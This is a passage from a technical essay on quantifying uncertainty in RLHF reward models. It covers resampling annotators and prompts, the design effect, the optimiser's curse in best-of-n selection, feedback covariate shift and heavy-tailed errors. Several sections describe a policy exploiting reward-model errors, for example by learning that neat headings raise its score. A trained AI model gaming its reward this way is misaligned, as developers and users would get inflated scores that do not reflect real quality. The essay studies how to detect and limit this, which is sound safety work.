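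Resampling individual comparisons makes the ensemble members too alike. Suppose 50 annotators each judged 200 pairs, and one of them strongly favours neat headings. Every resample contains about 126 of that person's 200 judgements, some more than once, so every member learns this preference to nearly the same degree. If the developer resampled whole annotators instead, about 36% of the members would be trained on none of that person's judgements, and others would be trained on two or three copies of them all. The members would then disagree about headings, as they should when the evidence comes from so few people.

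Recalibration could make up for this on average if the out-of-bag errors were reliable. Suppose the ensemble's error in the score gap has a standard deviation of 0.6 on new prompts. If the spread is 0.4, the recalibration factor α should be 1.5. If faulty resampling shrinks the spread to 0.2, α should rise to 3, which gives the same calibrated standard deviation of 0.6.

The out-of-bag errors are also too small, because information leaks from one comparison to another. An out-of-bag prediction should come from members that have learned nothing about the example. When four responses give six pairs, a resample that leaves out one pair still contains at least one of the other five with probability 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3% (97% with Gleave and Irving's weights of 0 or 2). The chance that it contains a pair with one of the same two responses is 98.2%. If A beat C and C beat B in the resample, a member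 trained on it can predict that A probably beats B.

A reward model can learn a lot from such overlaps. When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, their reward model overfitted after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and greatly improved accuracy on validation data. A model that has learned details of particular responses will predict left-out pairs of those responses better than pairs of responses it has not seen.

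If leakage halves the measured error in the example from 0.6 to 0.3, α is 1.5 instead of 3. The calibrated standard deviation is then 0.3, half what it should be, and a supposed 95% interval contains the true gap only about 67% of the time. Out-of-bag checks would not reveal the problem, because they use the same leaked predictions.

Leakage through annotators may be weaker. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that reward models, each trained on four of five groups of annotators, predicted the choices of annotators in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. But these annotators had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so a more varied group could show a larger difference.

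### How many independent comparisons is a data set worth?

Statisticians use a quantity called the design effect to measure how much information such overlap costs:

design effect = 1 + (ν − 1) × w.

Here w is the correlation between two judgements by the same annotator. To find ν, we count how many comparisons each comparison's annotator made, then average these counts over all comparisons. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative.

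If 50 annotators each make 200 comparisons, for 10,000 in total, ν is 200. If w is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 10,000 comparisons then give about as much information as 913 independent ones, and assuming independence makes standard errors too small by a factor of √10.95, or about 3.3.

Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators adds little information. If each of the 50 annotators judged 400 pairs instead of 200, the total would double to 20,000, but the effective number would rise only from 913 to 955, and it could never exceed 1,000 however many pairs they judged. Hiring another 50 annotators to judge 200 pairs each would also bring the total to 20,000, but the effective number would be about 1,826.

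Unequal workloads make the loss larger, because prolific annotators raise ν. The first stage of the helpful and harmless data contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons. If 20 people each made 4% of them, ν would be at least 1,400. With the same assumed correlation of 0.05, the data would be equivalent to only about 620 independent comparisons.

The formula applies directly to averages that use one number per comparison, such as how often annotators chose the longer response. It also applies to measured coverage. If intervals cover 90% of 10,000 independent test cases, the standard error of that figure is 0.3 percentage points. With a design effect of 10.95, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point.

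A reward model has no single design effect, because annotators differ more on some features than on others. They may disagree consistently about headings, giving a correlation of perhaps 0.2, while nearly all of them prefer correct arithmetic. The standard error for the effect of headings would then be 6.4 times too small, while the one for arithmetic might be about right, so multiplying every spread by 3.3 would be a poor correction. An annotator who is generous to every response causes no problem, because the generosity cancels when the same person compares two responses.

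### Resampling whole prompts or annotators

It is better to resample in groups. For prompts, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw prompts at random, putting each one back, until the number of draws equals the number of prompts in the data.
2. For each draw, add every comparison for that prompt to the resample. A prompt drawn twice contributes all its comparisons twice.
3. Train one ensemble member on the resample, and repeat for the other members.
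4. For each comparison, compute the out-of-bag mean and spread using only members whose resample did not include its prompt.

Resampling whole prompts prevents leakage between pairs that share a response. It has little downside, because developers usually have tens of thousands of prompts and each resample still leaves out about 37% of them. Gleave and Irving could have done something similar by drawing one weight of 0 or 2 for each Reddit post instead of each comparison. They found that resampling comparisons added little, but resampling posts or annotators might add more.

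Sometimes the group should be larger than a prompt, because a customer testing a product may send the same request many times with small changes. The InstructGPT researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening, allowed at most 200 prompts per customer, and put all of a customer's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test sets. For the helpful and harmless data, a developer should keep at least whole conversations together.

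Resampling annotators works the same way, except that the developer draws people and includes all their comparisons. If each prompt goes to only one annotator, this also keeps each prompt's comparisons together. If several annotators judge the same prompt, resampling annotators still treats their comparisons of that prompt as independent, and resampling prompts still treats one annotator's comparisons on different prompts as independent.

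The main limit is the number of annotators. Hahami and colleagues' formula for the precision of a variance can be applied to annotators instead of ensemble members. If annotators' tastes are normally distributed, the estimated variance between them has a relative error of about 20% with 50 annotators, 32% with 20 and 71% with five. With five, the bootstrap also underestimates this variance by 20% on average. Training more ensemble members doesn't correct either problem.

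UltraFeedback is the extreme case because GPT-4 labelled every comparison. Each resample would contain GPT-4's peculiarities, so the ensemble would agree on them however many prompts the developer drew. Only labels from other annotators could show how much the reward model depends on the choice of judge.

### Resampling both at once

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) proposed a method for resampling data that are grouped in two overlapping ways, such as film ratings grouped by customer and by film. For preference data, the developer would draw annotators and prompts separately, each with replacement, and keep the comparisons where a drawn annotator judged a drawn prompt. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that the numbers of draws multiply. If the developer draws an annotator twice and a prompt three times, the resample contains that annotator's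 comparisons for that prompt six times.

Owen analysed the method by splitting the variance of one judgement into a part V_a that depends on the annotator, a part V_p that depends on the prompt, and a remainder V_e. Let ν_a and ν_p be the values of ν for annotators and prompts. For an average over N judgements, the variances are approximately

- true variance: (ν_a × V_a + ν_p × V_p + V_e) / N
- resampling single comparisons: (V_a + V_p + V_e) / N
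- resampling both: ((ν_a + 2) × V_a + (ν_p + 2) × V_p + 3 × V_e) / N.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier 10,000 comparisons, assuming they cover 2,500 prompts, each judged by four different annotators. V_a is 0.05, V_p is 0.10 and V_e is 0.85. The rows for resampling only prompts or only annotators follow from the same reasoning.

| What is resampled | Variance × N | Standard error ÷ true value |
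|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Whole prompts | 1.30 | 0.34 |
| Whole annotators | 10.95 | 0.99 |
| Both | 13.25 | 1.09 |
| True variance | 11.25 | 1.00 |

Resampling whole annotators works best here because each annotator judged 200 pairs, while each prompt appears only four times. Resampling only prompts would stop the leakage between pairs but leave the standard error almost as inaccurate as before.

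Resampling both factors overestimates the variance, at most threefold. Owen and Eckles, in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2012), cite a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method in a very broad class is exactly right for such data. They argue that a moderate overestimate is much safer than an underestimate. In a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, ν, the number of ratings that share a customer or film with the average rating, was about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Resampling single ratings could therefore make the variance estimate tens of thousands of times too small if most of the variation came from differences between films.

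Owen also mentions a correction that subtracts twice the variance given by ordinary resampling. In the table, 13.25 − 2 × 1.00 gives exactly 11.25. A developer would have to train two ensembles to apply the correction, and the corrected variance could be negative for some predictions.

These formulas are for averages. Owen argues that a bootstrap that fails for an average cannot be trusted for anything more complicated, but success with averages does not prove that it works for a neural network.

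Resampling both annotators and prompts also leaves less data for each member. A resample contains about 40% of the distinct comparisons, instead of the usual 63%. An out-of-bag prediction without leakage requires a member whose training data includes neither the comparison's annotator nor its prompt, and only about 13.5% of members qualify. In an ensemble of 64, that leaves about nine members per comparison. In an ensemble of ten, about 60% of comparisons would have fewer than two such members, so those comparisons could not be used to compute α.

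Owen and Eckles replace the draws with random weights, which are easier to use on large data sets. In one version, each annotator and each prompt gets a weight of 0 or 2, and a comparison's weight is the product of the two, either 0 or 4. For a given comparison, the share of ensemble members trained on no data from its annotator or its prompt then rises to 25%, but each member trains on only 25% of the comparisons.

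### Holding groups out

A developer with a small ensemble can instead hold out some annotators and prompts before training and compute α from them. Suppose the developer holds out 10% of the annotators and 10% of the prompts from the 10,000 comparisons. If judgements are spread evenly, about 8,100 comparisons involve neither and can be used for training. Only about 100 involve both a held-out annotator and a held-out prompt. The other 1,800 share either an annotator or a prompt with the training data, so the developer must leave them out of both sets.

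The 100 clean comparisons would come from five annotators, too few for a precise α. Repeating the split with different groups, as the InstructGPT researchers did with annotators, uses more of the data but requires training a new ensemble each time. If the developer cares only about the preferences of these same annotators, they can hold out only prompts and keep far more comparisons.

Even with clean hold-out sets, the developer still needs a measure of the true gap to compute α.

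### Data collected in rounds

None of these methods fully handles data that developers collect in rounds. In the Reddit project, the researchers trained a reward model on the first comparisons, used it to produce new summaries, and asked annotators to compare those. The helpful and harmless data also came in stages. The first stage used one language model, the next used responses selected by an early reward model, usually from 16 candidates, and the last used policies that the researchers updated about once a week for five weeks.

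The new labels are still fresh judgements of the responses annotators saw, so they can be used to fit a reward model in the usual way. But the bootstrap does not capture how the responses might have changed. If a resample leaves out the early comparisons that made the first reward model favour long summaries, it still contains the long summaries that this model helped to produce.

Collecting comparisons in rounds also corrects overrating more readily than underrating. If the first reward model overrates a kind of response, the next policy produces more of it, and annotators can mark it down. But the policy rarely produces a good kind of response that the reward model underrates, so annotators have little chance to correct that mistake, and every resample of their comparisons has the same gap.

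A faithful bootstrap would repeat the whole process for each ensemble member, including the policy training and new labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that training its larger policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Doing this for 64 members would take about 20,000 GPU-days, and annotators would also have to be paid for the new labels. Resampling whole rounds is not a realistic substitute, because there are only a few rounds and each depends on the ones before it.

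Rounds can also differ in difficulty. About 8,700 of the Reddit comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest of these pairs, compared with about 80% of the easiest comparisons. An α computed from all rounds may therefore be wrong for the latest round, even before further optimisation changes the responses.

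The annotators may change too. The Reddit researchers worried that annotators' standards would drift with experience, so they repeated one type of comparison in most batches, and the results stayed roughly constant. The Anthropic researchers' mix of crowdworkers changed over time, and they thought that quality had probably improved. In such data, a difference between rounds could come from the responses, the people or both.

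Collecting comparisons in rounds is still useful because it gives the reward model examples of what newer policies write, but it means the bootstrap can no longer show the full uncertainty.

### Modelling differences between annotators

Instead of only resampling annotators, a developer can model how they differ. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, add a scale s to the Bradley–Terry formula:

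P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (r(A) − r(B))).

They call s the annotator's rationality and estimate it from characteristics such as age, education and familiarity with language models. If the gap is 1.0, an annotator with s = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, one with s = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and one with s = 0 chooses at random. An annotator with a negative s tends to choose the response with the lower reward.

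Doubling every s and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix part of the formula for s in advance. They then alternate between refining the reward estimates and the scale estimates. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model, they can derive confidence intervals without an ensemble. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time.

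Those simulated comparisons were independent, as the theory requires, but the real ones were not. Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from several language models, and turned the scores into 42,306 pairs. Each person contributed about 28 pairs on average, and many pairs share a response. The formula for the intervals still treats every pair as independent.

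Treating comparisons as independent matters most for the estimated effects of annotators' characteristics, because these characteristics are the same for all of a person's comparisons. For example, fluency in English raised s by 0.009, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.014. If the correlation within each annotator's data were about 0.1, the correct interval would be nearly twice as wide and would reach zero or come very close. PRISM has enough annotators to check this by resampling annotators instead of individual comparisons.

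Liu and colleagues also add the variances of two responses' scores to get an interval for the gap between them, arguing that the responses are independent because different language models wrote them. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so their errors are usually correlated. If the correlation is positive, adding the variances makes the interval too wide. Ignoring the overlap between comparisons tends to make it too narrow, but the two mistakes won't necessarily cancel.

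### Whose reward should the interval contain?

Liu and colleagues assume that everyone has the same underlying reward and that people differ only in how reliably they follow it. This assumption fits careless annotators better than annotators who want different things. In the example of explaining the blue sky to a child, suppose four in five annotators mildly prefer the textbook-like response B to response A, which uses an everyday comparison, with a reward gap r(A) − r(B) of −1. The rest are teachers who strongly prefer A, with a gap of 6.

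| Possible "true" gap | r(A) − r(B) | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all annotators' gaps | 0.4 | A |
| Gap implied by their combined choices | −0.35 | B |
| Gap for most annotators | −1 | B |
| Gap for teachers | 6 | A |

An ordinary reward model estimates the second value, because 41% of all judgements favour A. Liu and colleagues' model could give the teachers a negative s and treat them as unreliable, although they may be the best judges of what a child understands. Because each person has one scale for all comparisons, a negative s would also predict that teachers prefer wrong answers to correct ones.

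Better resampling does not settle which value is right. Suppose 50 annotators, ten of them teachers, make 10,000 judgements of pairs like this one. The standard error of the combined gap is about 0.02 if we resample single judgements and about 0.17 if we resample annotators. Resampling annotators gives a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 0. This interval correctly reflects the uncertainty about the combined gap, but it contains neither the average gap nor either group's gap. With more annotators, it would shrink towards −0.35, which matches no annotator's preference.

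To predict one new user's preference, the developer needs an interval that also accounts for differences between people. Here a 95% interval would have to run from −1 to 6, which would be calibrated but of little help in choosing a response.

A developer who knows which groups matter could treat each group's score as a separate output and apply Folie and Hutchinson's method for several outputs, with an α for each group. The developer could then look for responses that are likely to satisfy both teachers and other users, instead of averaging their preferences. But each group would need enough annotators of its own, and ten teachers would give only a rough idea of how much teachers differ.

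## What does optimisation do to a calibrated interval?

Optimisation can make intervals wrong even if the developer resampled whole prompts and annotators, found a usable measure of quality, and obtained the right coverage for responses from the starting policy. It favours responses that the reward model overrates, even when every candidate comes from the starting policy. Stronger optimisation also changes what the policy writes, so its responses may no longer resemble the calibration examples.

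### Selection among ordinary responses

Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score equals quality plus an independent standard normal error. For a response drawn at random, the interval "score ± 1" contains the true quality 68% of the time, so it is calibrated on average.

Now the developer draws 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the score overstates the winner's quality by about 1.25. This is more than the interval allows for, and the interval contains the true quality only about 38% of the time.

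| Responses drawn | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Coverage of score ± 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 60% |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 38% |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 4% |

Quality improves in every row, so this is not overoptimisation. The scores are still useful for choosing a response, but the intervals around them are not.

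Coverage averages 68%, but it is much lower for high-scoring responses. The interval contains the true quality for 84% of responses that score 0, 36% of those that score 2.5, and only 8% of those that score 4. Selecting for high scores therefore moves the developer towards the responses where coverage is lowest.

Shrinking the score corrects the interval in this example. Among all responses with a score of s, true quality averages s/2, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The interval s/2 ± 0.71 therefore has 68% coverage at every score. It keeps that coverage for the winner of best-of-n, for any n, because the developer chooses by score alone and the other responses' scores give no further information about the winner's quality. The corrected interval is also narrower than the original. To stay calibrated under selection, an interval should be calibrated at each score, which coverage averaged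 over all scores cannot show.

To shrink scores by the right amount, a developer has to know how large the errors are. If the error variance were 2 instead of 1, the right estimate would be s/3. The winner of best-of-16 would score 3.06 on average, and a developer who still halved the scores would expect a quality of 1.53 when the true average was 1.02. A developer who judges the size of the errors by ensemble spread can easily make this mistake, because the spread leaves out the error that all members share.

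In the recalibrated bootstrap, α changes only an interval's width, so it does not shrink the score estimates themselves. In the example, restoring 68% coverage would require an α of about 1.6 for best-of-16 and 2.6 for best-of-1,000, and nearly all the remaining misses would be scores that are too high.

A fitted model may already have done some of the shrinking, because regularisation and averaging both pull predictions towards the mean. An engineer can check this for alloys by grouping the out-of-bag predictions by size and comparing each group's average with the average measured value. The difficulty is that the check must succeed among the very highest predictions, where there are few examples. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the best-of-n winner as

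∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n − 1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

Here u is a response's rank by score among responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that rank. The rest of the formula describes how often a response of each rank wins. With n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A calibration set of 10,000 responses would contain only 100 such responses.

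Gui and colleagues also prove that drawing more responses can lower average quality only if Q falls somewhere as rank rises. They looked for such falls in public data with 32 responses per prompt, on five tasks where a program can check the answer. Failures among the top-ranked responses were rare, and all of them were in code generation. This is reassuring for moderate values of n, but 32 responses are too few to reveal a fall that matters only at n = 1,000.

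### The optimiser's curse

The same effect is familiar in decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

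Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but only slowly. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper printed 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found the mistake in their simulation.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the normal case. If candidates' errors are independent,

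expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × (standard deviation of the scores) × m_n,

where h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, and m_n is the average of the highest of n standard normal draws. The example above has h² = 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 = 1.25. A more accurate reward model suffers much less. With h² = 0.9, the overstatement in best-of-16 falls to 0.19, and a 68% interval of the correct width for random responses still covers about 62% of winners.

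Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the first accepted rewrite's measured gain was on average 9.1 percentage points higher than its gain on 600 fresh questions. Their model, which also accounts for accepting only improvements, predicted 9.0, though it was off by several points in some settings. In a separate check, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was 5.0 points too large on average, and shrinking it brought the average to within 0.6 points of the true advantage.

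Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which shrink each value towards what was plausible beforehand. Bayesian methods can also help intervals keep their coverage after selection. *Meta-analysis with a single study* compares ordinary 95% intervals with Bayesian ones in a simulated collection of trials. Both had 95% coverage over all trials. Among trials with statistically significant results, coverage fell to 90% for the ordinary intervals but stayed at 95% for the Bayesian ones.

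A Bayesian estimate normally requires a prior distribution for true quality, which nobody knows for language-model responses. Geneticists have a way around this, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes. If errors are normal with a variance of 1, Tweedie's formula gives

average quality at score s = s + (slope of log p(s)),

where p(s) is the density of the observed scores. In the example, log p(s) has slope −s/2, so the formula gives s/2 without any use of the prior. A developer could estimate p(s) from the scores of many responses. But the formula still needs the variance of the error, including the shared part, and the estimate of p(s) is least reliable at the extreme scores that selection favours.

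### A limit on the overstatement

A developer may prefer a guaranteed limit to an estimate. Afrin and Shihab derive one for an ensemble that scores K candidates and selects the one with the highest average score. The expected overstatement is at most

b + √(2 × v × log K).

The constant b is the ensemble's average offset for the prompt, and it cannot change which candidate wins. v measures the size of the remaining error in the average score, and equals the variance of that error if the errors are normal. The winner may also be worse than the best of the K candidates, with an expected loss of quality of at most 2 × √(2 × v × log K).

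The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, because of the logarithm. With v = 1 and b = 0, it is 2.35 for 16 candidates and 3.33 for 256, so searching 16 times as many candidates raises it by 41%. Halving the standard deviation of the error halves the limit at any K.

The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Candidates' errors need not be independent. If the search is adaptive, the assumption must hold for each new candidate given everything already tried. A policy that has learnt that neat headings raise its score breaks this condition, because its next response will probably contain headings, which makes the expected error positive. Afrin and Shihab therefore say that their result does not cover all training in which the policy keeps adapting to the evaluator.

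The limits held in all 120 simulated settings, which had normal errors, up to eight judges, up to 32 candidates and 50,000 prompts each. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its limit. These results confirm that the limits are cautious and hold when their assumptions do, but they are not evidence that real reward-model errors are normal.

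In practice, v is hard to estimate because it includes the error that all ensemble members share. If five members have a shared error with a variance of 1.2 and member-specific errors with a variance of 0.2 each, the correct v is 1.24, which gives a limit of 2.62 for 16 candidates. A developer who used the squared ensemble spread as v would get 0.2 and a limit of 1.05.

### When the responses themselves change

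So far, every candidate has come from the starting policy, but reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it writes different responses. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study the equivalent problem for engineers who use a fitted model to design proteins. They call it feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps.

1. Training inputs come independently from one distribution, and each receives a label.
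2. The training data determine a new distribution of inputs, for instance because an optimiser looks for inputs that the fitted model rates highly.
3. A test input comes from the new distribution, and its label depends on the input in the same way as before.

In ordinary covariate shift, the new inputs differ from the old ones but do not depend on which training examples were sampled, as when a reward model trained on short prompts is used on long ones. Under feedback covariate shift, the new inputs depend partly on the model's mistakes. If the annotators happened to like neat headings, the reward model overrates headings and the policy learns to write them. With other annotators, the reward model might have overrated everyday comparisons, and the policy would have learned to write those instead. Fannjiang and colleagues warn of "pathological" regions, where predictions are attractive but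 untrustworthy, and adapt conformal prediction to this kind of shift.

Best-of-n also produces feedback covariate shift, but it can make any one response at most n times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no fixed limit. In the sky example, a weak KL penalty made the wrong but polished response D more than 100 times as likely. Longer training on a real model can favour responses that the starting policy would almost never write.

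Folie and Hutchinson ran one small test of the recalibrated bootstrap under distribution shift. They predicted the stiffness of alloys, measured by either stretching the sample (tension) or squeezing it (compression). The training set had 60 measurements in tension and only 4 in compression, and the test set had 32 in compression. They repeated this 50 times with different draws and compared the method with constant-width intervals based on pooled out-of-bag errors.

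| Method | Coverage (target 0.68) | Typical error ÷ error bar (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated bootstrap | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Constant width | 0.38 | 2.12 |

The recalibrated bootstrap did much better because the trees' predictions differed more on compression, which widened its intervals where data were scarce. But its error bars were still too short. If the errors had been normally distributed, coverage of 0.61 would correspond to a ratio of 1.16 in the last column. The actual ratio was 1.35, which suggests that a few errors were far larger than their error bars.

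This was also a mild test. Nobody chose the alloys for their high predictions, so the model's predictions didn't influence the shift. The trees' predictions could also vary because each resample contained a different mixture of the four compression measurements. But if a policy produces a style that appears nowhere in the comparisons, resampling may change little about how the ensemble members score it.

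Palmer and colleagues warn that even calibrated spread might severely understate the error on unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that a Gaussian process's built-in error bar, which widens with distance from the training data but levels off far away, may do better there. They also cite earlier work on neural networks in which distance from the training data, measured in the network's internal representations, indicated the error more accurately than ensemble disagreement.

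Gui and colleagues showed that changing a reward model's input can make its top scores less reliable. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and had reward models score the same answers in different formats. When one reward model saw the answer without the question, best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and at n = 256 it was 6 percentage points below the peak. When they kept the usual layout but masked the question, accuracy did not fall significantly. The unfamiliar format therefore seems to have mattered more than the missing information.

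More comparisons of responses from the starting policy would not necessarily help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model can rarely represent human preferences exactly, so fitting it trades accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. With unlimited data, it becomes the best approximation for responses from the starting policy, but a different approximation would be best for the optimised policy. All members of a bootstrap ensemble make the same trade-off, so their disagreement need not reveal it.

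Stability and good average calibration do not rule out the problem either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment can beat a random one. A standard method, which uses the same fitted model to choose the assignments and to predict their results, still estimated gains of about 60%. A version with bootstrapping also produced large, stable estimates of gains.

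Bastani and colleagues show that evaluating a choice with a second model trained on separate data does not remove the optimiser's curse when both models have the same bias. It does remove the error that comes from the chooser exploiting random noise, which is the usual explanation of the curse. Regularisation pulls predictions towards a default value where data are scarce, and the resulting bias can be small over the historical data and large over the cases that an optimised policy creates. A fresh reward-model ensemble trained on new comparisons of the same kind could therefore confirm an inflated score.

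### Why fat tails matter

Calibrated intervals are often based on a normal distribution, but Folie and Hutchinson found that out-of-bag residuals had slightly fatter tails. With normal errors, one in 1,000 exceeds 3.1 error bars. If the errors instead follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the error bars still correctly cover 68% of cases, one in 1,000 exceeds 8.5 error bars. This hardly matters for a single random response, which will almost never have such a large error, but best-of-1,000 picks the response with the highest predicted reward and so favours responses whose reward is greatly overestimated.

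Fat tails also change what a high score means. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. A score of 10 requires an error of 9 on a good response or 10 on a bad one. Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so the response is almost certainly good. Under the Student t distribution, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely. The table gives the chance that a response is good under each distribution, and includes the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, as an intermediate case.

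| Distribution of the error | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student t (3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 60% | 51% |

At a score of 3, the last two rows look alike, so a developer with ordinary data could easily confuse them. Gui and colleagues prove the general pattern when errors are independent and quality is bounded. As n grows, the winner's average quality approaches the maximum with normal errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the starting policy's average.

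Afrin and Shihab's limit also fails in the heavy-tailed case. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider errors whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like e^(−t^θ). The largest of n such errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 16 to 256 candidates therefore multiplies the largest error by about 1.4 for normal errors (θ = 2) and by about 4 when θ = 0.5.

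A KL penalty may not help either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, another policy exists with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the first that is arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof uses a policy that changes only a tiny share of the responses. Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t², so one response in 100 million scores above 10,000. If the policy produces one such response in every 1,000, its average score rises by at least about 10. The other 99.9% of its responses stay the same, so average quality barely changes, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and a KL penalty would discourage it.

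Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of quality. To see whether the tails are light in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of ordinary responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

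So the extreme scenario looks unlikely for those two models. It also depends on training finding the harmful policy, which the theorem does not show will happen, and capping the reward prevents it. However, light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are harmless, because the reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors violate this assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and finds that both the weight of the tails and the way error depends on quality matter.

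Normal errors can do harm if they vary more for bad responses than for good ones. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. With few candidates, a correct answer usually wins. With many, the wider spread of the wrong answers produces the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

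n = exp(gap in means² / (2 × gap in standard deviations²)),

which is about 7 here. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.25, it would be about 3,000. A small difference in spread, which might be invisible in ordinary calibration data, therefore decides whether best-of-64 is safe.

Gui and colleagues simulated errors of this kind. In one setting where best-of-n failed, the reward model still ranked random pairs correctly 83% of the time. In the worst setting, heavy selection gave lower quality than choosing a response at random.

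### Measuring each choice or trusting a frozen model

An engineer searching for new materials faces both selection and shift, but measures each chosen candidate and refits the model, so an overrated candidate wastes only one experiment. Each new measurement also enters the out-of-bag calculation, so α gradually adjusts to the kinds of candidate the search selects.

A frozen reward model receives no such corrections, even though the policy may be updated many times. Ackermann and colleagues note that the reward model matches the policy's responses only at the first update, and that the mismatch grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the reward model overrates a style, it gives that style the same undeserved reward at every update, so the policy keeps producing more of it.

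Reusing a fixed evaluation over many rounds can inflate its scores. Hu and Tang measured this in self-improvement loops that reuse a set of questions and have no reward model. After 11 to 20 rounds with the same 16 questions, accuracy on those questions was inflated by 13.6 percentage points relative to fresh questions. With 256 questions, the inflation was 1.7 points. Drawing new questions each round prevents old errors from carrying over, but it did not improve final accuracy in the one setting where they tried it. Fresh measurements prevent inflated scores more reliably than they improve outcomes.

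The two loops also use uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose an engineer needs an alloy with a strength of 12. Alloy X has a predicted strength of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and alloy Y has a predicted strength of 9.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Y's larger standard deviation gives it an 11% chance of reaching the target, compared with 2% for X, so the engineer tests Y. Now suppose X and Y are responses and the numbers are reward scores. A cautious developer might subtract one standard deviation from each score, giving 9 for X and 7.5 for Y, and train the policy towards X.

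Errors in the intervals therefore affect the engineer and the developer differently. If an interval is too wide, the engineer runs an unnecessary test but learns something from it, while the developer steers the policy away from a response that may be good and never finds out. If an interval is too narrow, the engineer may overlook a promising alloy, while the developer may reward a bad response thousands of times because the penalty is too small to discourage it.

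The engineer's search succeeds when one alloy meets the targets, however many failed before it, whereas users receive whatever the trained policy writes, including its failures. Folie and Hutchinson's search used the intervals only to rank candidates. In reinforcement learning, a penalty based on the intervals depends on their actual width, because the developer must weigh the penalty against the reward.

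## Do uncertainty penalties reduce overoptimisation in practice?

A developer who distrusts some of an ensemble's scores must still give the policy one number for each response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the members' scores:

- Mean: average the scores.
- Worst member: take the lowest score.
- Variance penalty: take the mean and subtract λ times the variance of the scores.

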